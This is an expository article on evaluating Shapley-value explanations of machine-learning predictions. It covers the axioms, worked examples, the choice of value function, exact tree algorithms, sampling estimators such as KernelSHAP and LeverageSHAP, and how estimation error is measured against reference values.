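# Evaluating Shapley-value explanations: estimation error, stability and usefulness

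## Shapley explanations and the four questions an evaluation can ask

A Shapley-value explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the features the model used. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a default risk of 30%, while the average applicant gets 12%. The explanation splits the difference of 18 percentage points among income, loan amount, existing debts and the other inputs, with a positive number for each feature that raised the risk and a negative number for each that lowered it. Lloyd Shapley proposed the calculation in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s, as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain individual classifications before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the approach its current name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).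 Lundberg and Lee also released the best-known software for it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that lenders, hospitals and public services treat such explanations as authoritative, using them to justify outcomes to the people concerned, guide human review and demonstrate compliance with regulation. People evaluating an explanation have checked at least four different things, which are easiest to tell apart after working through the arithmetic.

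### Attributions and the value function

An attribution is the number that an explanation assigns to one feature for one prediction. For a linear model with output β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the product βᵢxᵢ is a sensible attribution for feature i, although *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even this product implicitly compares xᵢ with the alternative value 0. When features interact, the effect of one depends on the value of another, so no single coefficient gives a feature's attribution, and the explanation must also assign the credit for their joint effect.

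Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. The profit is v(S) when the set S of employees works that day. Employee i's Shapley value is a weighted average of the difference i makes to the profit of every possible group of colleagues. When the method is applied to a model, the features replace the employees, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so whoever computes the explanation has to fill in the absent features, using either a fixed baseline or values drawn from the data. This choice changes v and therefore the attributions.

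With N for the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to the set S, which is the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. If the features arrive one at a time, with all d! orders equally likely, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the features after i can arrive in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. The Shapley value is therefore also the average of feature i's marginal contributions over all arrival orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this second form as more convenient for sampling.

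### A three-feature example

Take the model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1), and let absent features take the value 0. The first two terms are linear effects. The third is an interaction, so feature 3 has no effect unless feature 1 is also present. The three features have eight subsets, called coalitions in game theory.

| Features present | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
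| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 12 |

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a three-player game by listing all six arrival orders and recording what each player adds on arrival. The same layout applies here.

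| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The exact Shapley values are 7, 2 and 3. The subset formula gives the same values. For feature 1, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {2, 3}, so its value is 4/3 + 4/6 + 10/6 + 10/3 = 7. The 6 units of the interaction go to whichever of features 1 and 3 is added second. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each receives 3 units.

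### The axioms

Many other rules could divide 12 units among three features, and the usual argument for the Shapley value rests on four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to v(N) − v(∅), which here means 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. Symmetry requires two features to get the same attribution if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them. The dummy axiom, sometimes called the "null player" axiom, requires a feature that never changes v, whatever set it joins, to get zero. Linearity requires the attributions for v + w to equal the attributions for v plus those for w, so the explanation of an average of two models is the average of their explanations, provided that both explanations treat absent features the same way.

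Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, starts from games whose value is 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives 0 to features outside T, and symmetry and efficiency together divide the 1 equally among the features in T. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the attributions for all of them. The example model is already such a sum. Its term 4x₁ gives 4 to feature 1, 2x₂ gives 2 to feature 2, and 6x₁x₃ gives 3 each to features 1 and 3. The totals are 7, 2 and 3, the same as from averaging over orders.

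Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties. Their local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and missingness gives zero attribution to a feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs.

All of these are statements about v, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as statements about the model. Under some value functions, a feature that the model's formula never uses gets credit, and the dummy axiom still holds.

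### Why exact values are expensive

The formula needs v for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Three features need eight evaluations, ten need 1,024, twenty need 1,048,576 and thirty need more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey call exact evaluation generally infeasible above 20 features. A single evaluation can also take a lot of computation, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes. When v(S) is an average over rows of background data, each coalition takes as many model calls as there are rows. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases from a credit dataset with only ten features, using 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions per case. This required roughly 920 million filled-in inputs and took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

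Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, so an efficient exact method for every value function is very unlikely to exist. Some kinds of model are easier. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. For ensembles of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the branching structure to compute exact values in polynomial time. Without such structure, and with more than a handful of features, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) says that one has to estimate the values, which in practice means evaluating a sample of the coalitions.

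### Four questions

People who design estimators ask whether the estimate is close to the exact value. Suppose an estimator samples only one arrival order, 1, 2, 3, and returns attributions of 4, 2 and 6. These add up to 12, so they pass a check of the efficiency axiom, yet the attribution for feature 1 is 3 too low, the one for feature 3 is 3 too high, and the ranking of the two is reversed. Tests of this kind take the value function as given. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on estimators that sample in pairs, explicitly sets aside the debate over the right value function and measures sampling error against the exact values for a fixed one. A small error in such a test means that the computation is accurate, but it doesn't answer an objection to the choice of v.

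Auditors often have no exact value to compare with, but they can run the software again and check whether the results agree. If the one-order estimator draws 3, 2, 1 the second time, it returns 10, 2 and 0, and feature 3 drops from the top of the list to the bottom. Hwang and colleagues show the same problem on real credit data with an applicant they call Alice, whose loan application a model rejects. One run of the explanation software ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, with the same trained model and the same application, ranks three different features highest, namely savings status, checking account status and credit history. Anyone who has to tell Alice what to change, or to check what a lender told her, needs to know how often this happens. Agreement between runs does not guarantee accuracy, because an estimator that always used the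 order 1, 2, 3 would return the same wrong answer every time. Auditors can also vary the background data, refit the model or change the input slightly, and each of these tests a different kind of stability.

A developer hunting for a bug wants to know whether the attributions match the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the example of body weight and body mass index, which are strongly correlated. A developer may need to know which one the model uses, and the marginal version of the Shapley value can distinguish them. The obvious way to test the attributions is to change an input and observe the output. In the three-feature example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 10, setting x₃ to 0 lowers it by 6, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 2. The exact Shapley values are 7 for x₁, 3 for x₃ and 2 for x₂. The ranking matches the test, but the amounts for x₁ and x₃ differ even though there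 is no estimation error. This is because deleting one feature measures its effect when all the others are present, whereas the Shapley value averages its effect over all the sets of features it could join. Whether the mismatch counts against the explanation depends on which of these effects the developer wanted to know.

Decision-makers want to know whether the attributions help with a task. A fraud analyst reviewing flagged payments benefits from them only if they lead to better or faster decisions, so a test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran such a comparison with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight versions of the Shapley value they tried improved participants' performance, although the explanations made participants more confident.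 Estimation error is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the attributions shown were close to their reference values. Programs can also use attributions, for example to discard weak features before retraining a model, and researchers can measure that benefit without recruiting participants.

Lundberg and Lee had touched on most of these questions in 2017 without separating them. They plotted the estimated attribution of one feature in a decision tree as the number of model evaluations grew, with the 10th and 90th percentiles of 200 repeated estimates, which bears on both closeness and agreement. They also used attributions to choose a fifth of the pixels to mask in images of a handwritten 8, and measured how far the classifier's output moved towards 3. Finally, they asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to divide credit in short stories. In one story, three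 men earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. They score 5, 4 and 0, so the profit is $5, and the Shapley division is $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the competing methods LIME and DeepLIFT, which is evidence that people find the Shapley division natural. The participants did not use the attributions to make a decision, so the experiment could not have detected a gain in usefulness.

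### The older distinction behind the questions

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that much research on interpretable models in general rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is, and the four questions refine that distinction.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity, such as the sparsity of a model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the class of models in question, but that it may also suit immature methods or cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's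 output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The participants can be lay people, which makes these studies less expensive. Application-grounded evaluation measures how well domain experts perform the real task or a part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to use explanations written by humans as a baseline.

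In this scheme, an evaluation is functionally grounded if it measures closeness to the exact value, agreement between runs, match with the model's behaviour or gain in a later computation. Testing whether an explanation helps a person requires one of the other two kinds of evaluation. Most published evaluations of attributions are functionally grounded, so they need no participants. Sarpong and Commey find that application-grounded evaluations are rare, though they are often the most relevant to an actual decision.

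Doshi-Velez and Kim held that performance on a proxy should reflect performance in real settings, and they listed the choice of proxy for each application as an open problem. They proposed building a large matrix with a row for every real task, a column for every method and a measured result in each cell, then looking for hidden factors that make some tasks alike. They expected filling the matrix to take a lot of resources, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

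## Choosing the Shapley value to be estimated and computing a reference

Estimation error is the distance between an estimated Shapley value and a reference value, both of which depend on the value function. Before measuring the error, a tester has to decide how to fill in absent features and then compute the resulting Shapley values more accurately than the estimator under test can.

### Three ways to fill in absent features

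Let x be the input to explain, and let (x_S, z) be a mixed input that takes the features in S from x and the others from a second input z. The three value functions are:

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b), where b is one fixed input.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)], where Z is a random row of the data.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over cases that agree with x on the features in S.

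Many authors call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational".

The baseline version needs one model call per coalition and no sampling, but someone has to choose the baseline b. In their survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1. Using the feature means as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, but nobody has the mean gender. In images, a region that resembles the mean gets too little credit.

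Marginal Shapley values do not depend on a single reference input, because they average the baseline Shapley values over all the rows used as baselines. This averaging treats absent features as independent of the present ones, so a mixed input may combine one person's weight with another's body mass index (BMI), and the model then makes a prediction for somebody who could not exist.

The conditional version uses only realistic combinations of feature values, but it requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of present ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but suggested the marginal one as an approximation because the conditional one is hard to compute. As a result, two programs that output "SHAP values" can be computing different quantities.

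### A case with correlated features

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where feature 2 is present alone. There, the marginal version draws x₁ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0. The conditional version draws x₁ from its distribution given x₂ = 1, which has mean 0.8 because a high x₂ makes a high x₁ likely.

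Under the marginal version, feature 1 adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional version, feature 1 adds 1 if it arrives first and 0.2 if it arrives second, which averages to 0.6. Feature 2 adds 0.8 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, which averages to 0.4.

Suppose an estimator returns the exact marginal values and a tester scores it against the conditional ones. Each value is off by 0.4, so the mean squared error is (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16, and a larger budget will not reduce it. For a general correlation ρ, the conditional values are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, and the mean squared error is ρ²/4, which is zero only when the features are uncorrelated.

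Published comparisons can measure an estimator against a different Shapley value from the one it estimates. In the master's thesis *Explainable Machine Learning*, Kasperek (2024) compared Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimator, which assumes independent features, with versions that model the dependence between features. On three real datasets, the modified versions came closer to the exact Shapley values. If those exact values account for dependence, part of KernelSHAP's error comes from assuming independence, and better sampling would not remove it.

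### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the application. Marginal values are true to the model because they describe how it uses its inputs. Conditional values describe which features carry information about the output, even if the model doesn't use them, and so are true to the data.

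Their example for marginal values is a bank. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the amount that resetting the feature to its mean removes from the log odds. The experiment shows that marginal values describe how the model responds to a changed input, but it could hardly have favoured conditional values.

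To illustrate the case for conditional values, they used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as causes and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. A dropped gene gets a marginal value of zero even if it is one of the true causes. Conditional values share the credit within the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list. Another way to share credit is to fit an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so that even the marginal values reflect the correlation.

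People disagree most sharply about features that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not BMI. When they included BMI in the list of features to explain, its conditional Shapley values were well above zero, and the other features lost importance. They think this can help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even after developers remove the attribute itself.

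Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, draw the opposite lesson. If a fairness rule forbids a feature and the model doesn't use it, a large conditional value for that feature may lead an auditor to think the model does. In their diabetes data, a lasso ignored seven of ten features, but all seven had nonzero conditional values. They conclude that Shapley's uniqueness theorem cannot determine which v to use, because it holds separately for each v, and they defend baseline values with a uniqueness result stated in terms of the model.

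The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because people use Shapley values for different purposes. A large conditional value for BMI is good evidence that the predictions vary with BMI across the population, which is what an auditor looking for proxies needs to know. It is not evidence that the formula uses BMI, which is what a developer looking for a bug usually needs to know.

Being true to the model also has a drawback. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) considers one quantity recorded in two units, such as a price in two currencies. Two linear formulas can give identical predictions on all real data while one puts most of its weight on the first currency and the other on the second. Marginal values then credit different features for the same prediction, depending on the formula. This matters little to a developer who has only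 one of the formulas in production, but it would mislead a scientist who wants to learn about prices.

Some researchers would settle such cases with a causal graph, a diagram showing which features influence others. Chen and colleagues prefer marginal and conditional values in most practical work, because people rarely know the graph.

### Enumeration and games with known answers

With few features, a tester can evaluate v on every coalition and apply the formula. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* did this in its experiments on images cut into a 4 × 4 grid of patches, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coalitions. Grey pixels replaced the absent patches, so each coalition needed only one model call. Averaging over 100 background rows instead would have taken about 6.6 million calls.

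They also constructed games with 40, 80 and 160 players whose exact values follow from a formula. Each game is a weighted sum of the all-or-nothing group games from Shapley's proof, so computing the values doesn't require enumerating coalitions. But the designer chooses the groups and weights, so the mix of interactions may differ from that in real models.

Conditional values have few such test cases. One is a linear model with normally distributed features, for which the conditional means have a closed form. Chen, Janizek and colleagues still sum over all subsets, which takes exponential time, but they do it only once, to compute matrices that do not depend on the input. They can then explain each input with a few matrix multiplications.

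### Exact algorithms for trees

TreeSHAP exploits the fact that only the features tested on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it, and in a decision tree of depth D each path tests at most D features. Linearity allows the algorithm to treat each leaf separately and add the results over all leaves and trees. Its two variants use different value functions.

The path-dependent variant, described in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg et al., 2019), defines v(S) by a walk down the tree. At a split on a present feature, the walk follows the branch that x takes. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows went each way. Repeating the walk for every subset takes time proportional to TLM·2^M, for T trees with at most L leaves and M features.

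The fast algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) sends all the subsets down the tree together. At each node, it records the proportion of subsets that arrive, separately for each subset size, because the Shapley weight depends on size. It extends this record when the path reaches a new feature. At the leaf, it removes one feature at a time from the record to find that feature's contribution. This reduces the running time to O(TLD²).

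The interventional variant computes marginal values from a background dataset. It compares x with one background row z at a time, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. Suppose the path to a leaf requires x's values for a features and z's values for another c features, while any remaining tests on the path accept both inputs. A mixed input reaches the leaf only if all a features are present and all c are absent. For a leaf with prediction p, and both a and c at least 1, each of the a features gets

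p × (a − 1)! c! / (a + c)!

and each of the c features gets

−p × a! (c − 1)! / (a + c)!

If p = 12, a = 2 and c = 1, the three attributions are 2, 2 and −4. They sum to 0, as they should, because neither x nor z reaches this leaf. The algorithm averages such results over the background rows.

Both variants are exact for their own value functions, but the path-dependent one often differs from the conditional values it is meant to approximate. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes this to an implicit assumption that the feature at a split is independent of the remaining features. In the correlated example, a tree that represents f = x₁ has no split on x₂, so knowing x₂ does not affect the walk. The path-dependent values are therefore (1, 0), up to the tree's approximation of f, while the conditional values are (0.6, 0.4).

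Path-dependent Shapley values also depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Take two yes/no features and a model that outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose both are "yes" in 40% of the training rows, both are "no" in 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. For an input with two "yes" values, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for each feature. The path-dependent values are 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.15 for feature 2 if the tree splits on feature 1 first, and the reverse if it splits on feature 2 first, although both trees compute the same function.

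In the SHAP software, the feature_perturbation setting selects the TreeSHAP variant, so the name "TreeSHAP" alone does not identify the value function used for a benchmark's reference. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) lists the interventional variant as the default at that time.

### Numerical methods with a stated tolerance

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, developed a method for product games, in which each feature j has a factor uⱼ and v(S) is the product of the factors in S. To average over coalitions without listing them, they include each feature other than i independently with probability t. Feature j then contributes an expected factor of 1 − t + tuⱼ, and independence allows them to multiply these factors together. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley weights:

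φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ over j ≠ i of (1 − t + tuⱼ) dt

With two features and factors 3 and 2, v rises from 1 for the empty set to 6 for both features. The integrals are 2 × ∫(1 + t)dt = 3 and 1 × ∫(1 + 2t)dt = 2, which add up to the required 6 − 1 = 5.

The function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum at selected points, computes this integral exactly with d/2 points, rounded up. With two features, the only point needed is t = 1/2. If an absolute error of up to ε per feature is acceptable, far fewer points are often enough, and a bound computed from the factors gives a sufficient number in advance.

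Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a survival model with 396,065 features. The exact rule needed 198,033 points and about 311 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. With ε set to one millionth, the method selected 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. The largest difference from the exact rule's output was about 0.0000002.

The guarantee does not cover rounding error. The model must also be a sum of products over features, a form that includes tree ensembles, many kernel methods and some regression models. For logistic regression, the method explains the odds because exact Shapley values for the probability are intractable in general. The resulting reference therefore cannot be used to score an explanation of the probability.

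### Long runs and large-game formulas

When a model has no convenient structure, testers can get a reference by running an estimator for much longer than any of the runs under test. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* does this in an example with 50 players, each a US state. Here v(S) measures how well a model trained on data from the states in S predicts incomes in Pennsylvania, so each evaluation requires fitting a new model. The reference comes from an independent run of an existing estimator, OFA, with 4000n evaluations, or 200,000 for n = 50. The runs under test use at most 200n, or 10,000.

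Such a reference also has sampling error. If the long run is unbiased and independent of the run under test, its mean squared error adds to every score. For an estimator whose mean squared error is inversely proportional to the budget, a run twenty times as long has one twentieth of the error. That is small beside OFA's error at 200n, but a competitor with 10% of OFA's error would appear to have 15%, so the reference reduces the measured advantage of the best methods. A biased long run would be worse, because it would favour estimators with the same bias. Testers can measure the random error by making two independent long runs, since half the mean squared difference between them estimates the error of either one.

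For very large games, a formula can sometimes replace a long run as the reference. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which data owners pool their datasets. If the utility changes smoothly with the pooled data and the other owners are random draws from one population, an owner's Shapley value approaches a simple leading term as the number of owners grows. This term depends on the size of the owner's dataset and on how it differs from the rest in ways that affect the utility. With I owners, the value is typically of order (log I)/I, and the expected gap between it and the leading term is of order 1/I. The relative gap shrinks only like 1/log I, so going from a thousand owners to a million roughly halves it. The result concerns data owners, and model features rarely resemble random draws from a population.

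### Error from the background sample

A reference for marginal values usually averages over a finite set of background rows, and computing it exactly does not remove the sampling error. In the correlated example, the marginal attribution for feature 1 is 1 minus the mean of x₁ in the background set. With 100 random rows, this mean typically differs from 0 by about 0.1, so full enumeration may return 0.9 or 1.1 instead of 1. With 10,000 rows, the typical difference is 0.01. The survival-model explanations in *QuadraSHAP* used 30 background patients. They were accurate to many decimal places for the average over those 30, but may be much less accurate for patients in general.

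Background sets are kept small because larger ones take more computation. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) notes that people often use the first 100 training rows or a random 100. A sample that small can miss uncommon values. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the rows by clustering when computation limits the set to a few. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave more consistent attributions and rankings, and it recommends using as many rows as possible. That study covered one dataset and one deep-learning model, so it cannot establish a general minimum size.

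This error still affects the explanations users receive, but it cancels out of a benchmark's score if the estimator and the reference use the same rows. If the estimator and the reference use different rows, the score combines this error with the error from sampling coalitions.

### Over-informative and under-informative explanations

A reference for conditional values is harder to compute, because nobody knows the true conditional distributions outside artificial data. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone 5.879 feet tall. Few people in a dataset have exactly that height, so an average over exact matches may include only one person. Testers can accept near matches, assume a normal distribution, or train another model to predict the output from any subset of features. All of these introduce error, and the last requires a model that is accurate for exponentially many subsets.

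Zhao and colleagues split the total error into two parts. Let φ̂ₙ be the attribution that a method computes from n observations, φ̂_∞ the attribution it would reach with unlimited data, and φ the true conditional value. Then

φ̂ₙ − φ = (φ̂ₙ − φ̂_∞) + (φ̂_∞ − φ)

The difference φ̂ₙ − φ̂_∞ is the observation bias, which comes from sparse data. Zhao and colleagues call an explanation with large observation bias over-informative, since it may credit features that carry no information. The difference φ̂_∞ − φ is the structural bias, which comes from wrong assumptions. They call an explanation with large structural bias under-informative, since it misses real relationships. Stronger assumptions often reduce the need for data but increase structural bias.

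They illustrate over-informativeness with two independent features and 100 observations, one of which is an outlier. The outlier's value on the irrelevant feature occurs only once, so the conditional mean is estimated from that row's prediction alone and comes out 10 too high. The irrelevant feature therefore gets an attribution of 5 instead of 0. Sundararajan and Najmi had found that in the extreme case where every value in x is unique in the data, exact matching gives all the features equal attributions, whatever the model does.

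Both failures can occur in the correlated example. Exact matching on a unique x₂ sets v({2}) to 1, which gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5). Assuming independence sets v({2}) to 0 and gives (1, 0). The true conditional values are (0.6, 0.4), so the mean squared error is 0.01 for exact matching and 0.16 for assuming independence. If the correlation were 0, the true values would be (1, 0), but exact matching would still return (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.25.

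Zhao and colleagues use the framework to judge common methods. Exact matching has no structural bias, but its observation bias is large when data are sparse. Near matching can have either bias, depending on how close a match must be, and so can a trained model, depending on whether it overfits or underfits. They find that path-dependent TreeSHAP is usually under-informative. A fixed baseline has no observation bias, because it estimates nothing from the data, but its structural bias can be large. Their experiments on bike-rental and census data agreed with this analysis. These judgments all treat the conditional value as the truth. For a developer who wants marginal values, the independence assumption is part of the definition, so a result that is "under-informative" in this sense is not a mistake.

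### From small models to large ones

Testers can enumerate coalitions for 16 image patches and run exact algorithms on forests, but many users apply the same estimators to large neural networks, where neither is possible. The number of features alone is a poor guide to whether the results will carry over. In the *QuadraSHAP* experiments, the number of points needed for a given accuracy grew with the number of features in three kinds of model, but stayed at four or five in kernel ridge regression as the features increased from 50 to 1,000. Whether results carry over also depends on interactions and budget. In the 2026 benchmark's artificial games, the more flexible of two versions of a new estimator lost its lead as the number of players grew and the budget per player shrank. A long independent run on a few cases from the large model takes a lot of compute, but it tests the estimator on the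 interactions in that model.

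## Measuring estimation error

Once the reference values are available, a tester runs the estimator several times with a set budget and compares the results with them. The repeated runs separate two sources of error. Bias is the gap between the reference and the average estimate over many runs. Variance is the average squared distance between single runs and their own average. For each feature,

E[(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)²] = (E[φ̂ᵢ] − φᵢ)² + Var(φ̂ᵢ)

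so the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging more runs reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

### Sampling arrival orders

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much v changes with each addition. The estimate for a feature is the average of its recorded changes over all sampled orders. Each order needs v for d + 1 coalitions, but all orders share the empty and full coalitions, so each new order requires d − 1 further evaluations.

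This estimate is unbiased, because the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Its variance comes from interactions. In the three-feature example, whose exact values are (7, 2, 3), feature 1 adds 4 in half of the orders and 10 in the other half. Its estimate has a variance of 9 from one order and 9/r from the average of r independent orders. The standard error is 3/√r, which is 0.3 for 100 orders and 0.1 for 900. Feature 2 has no interactions, so its estimate is always exact.

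An order gives each feature only one marginal contribution. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) gets more out of each evaluation by rewriting the Shapley value as a difference between two sums:

φᵢ = Σ over S containing i of p(|S| − 1) v(S) − Σ over S without i of p(|S|) v(S)

Here p(s) = s!(d − s − 1)!/d! is the weight in Shapley's formula. For feature 1 in the example, the coalitions that contain it contribute 4/3 + 6/6 + 10/6 + 12/3 = 8. Subtracting the total for the other coalitions, 2/6 + 2/3 = 1, gives a Shapley value of 7. An estimator can sample coalitions, divide each term by the probability of drawing its coalition, and use each v(S) for all d features at once.

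MSR is also unbiased, but its variance depends on the size of v(S) itself, whereas the variance of estimators that use marginal contributions depends on the differences in v between neighbouring coalitions (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). If a model's outputs all rise by 1,000, the marginal contributions stay the same, but the terms that MSR samples become much larger and so does its variance.

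### Fitting a weighted regression

KernelSHAP looks for numbers a₁, …, a_d such that v(∅) plus the sum of aᵢ over the features in S comes close to v(S) for every S. It minimises

Σ over S of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i ∈ S of aᵢ ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ s (d − s) C(d, s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The outer sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, and a constraint forces the aᵢ to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution over all coalitions is exactly the Shapley values.

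With three features, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, 1/6. With credits of (7, 2, 3), the additive formula differs from v(S) by 3 for four of them and matches it for the other two, so the squared errors sum to 36. Moving one unit of credit between features 1 and 3, in either direction, raises the sum to 40.

In practice, KernelSHAP solves the problem for a sample of coalitions. If it draws only {1} and {2}, whose values are 4 and 2, the constraint assigns the remaining 6 units to feature 3. This gives (4, 2, 6), the same result as the order 1, 2, 3. As the budget approaches 2^d, the estimates converge to the exact values, a property called consistency. At smaller budgets the solution can be biased because it is not a plain average of the sampled values. Chen and colleagues report that the original KernelSHAP seems unbiased in practice at moderate sample sizes, and that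 another version is provably unbiased.

Removing the bias can increase the total error. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* treats the unbiased version of KernelSHAP as equivalent to MSR. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, MSR had a mean squared error of 0.022, almost 700 times that of LeverageSHAP, a biased regression method (0.000032).

LeverageSHAP, by Musco and Witter, solves the same regression but samples coalitions differently. KernelSHAP samples them in proportion to their regression weight, which favours very small and very large coalitions. With 100 features, it draws coalitions of size 1 about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50. LeverageSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how much one data point can influence a regression, and therefore draws all sizes equally often. Both methods are most accurate when v is nearly additive. If v is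 exactly additive, they return exact values once the sampled coalitions determine all the coefficients.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

In the three-feature example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (4, 2, 6) and its reverse gives (10, 2, 0). Their average, (7, 2, 3), is exact. Averaging any other order with its reverse also gives the exact values, because features 1 and 3 each get the 6 units of the interaction in one of the two orders.

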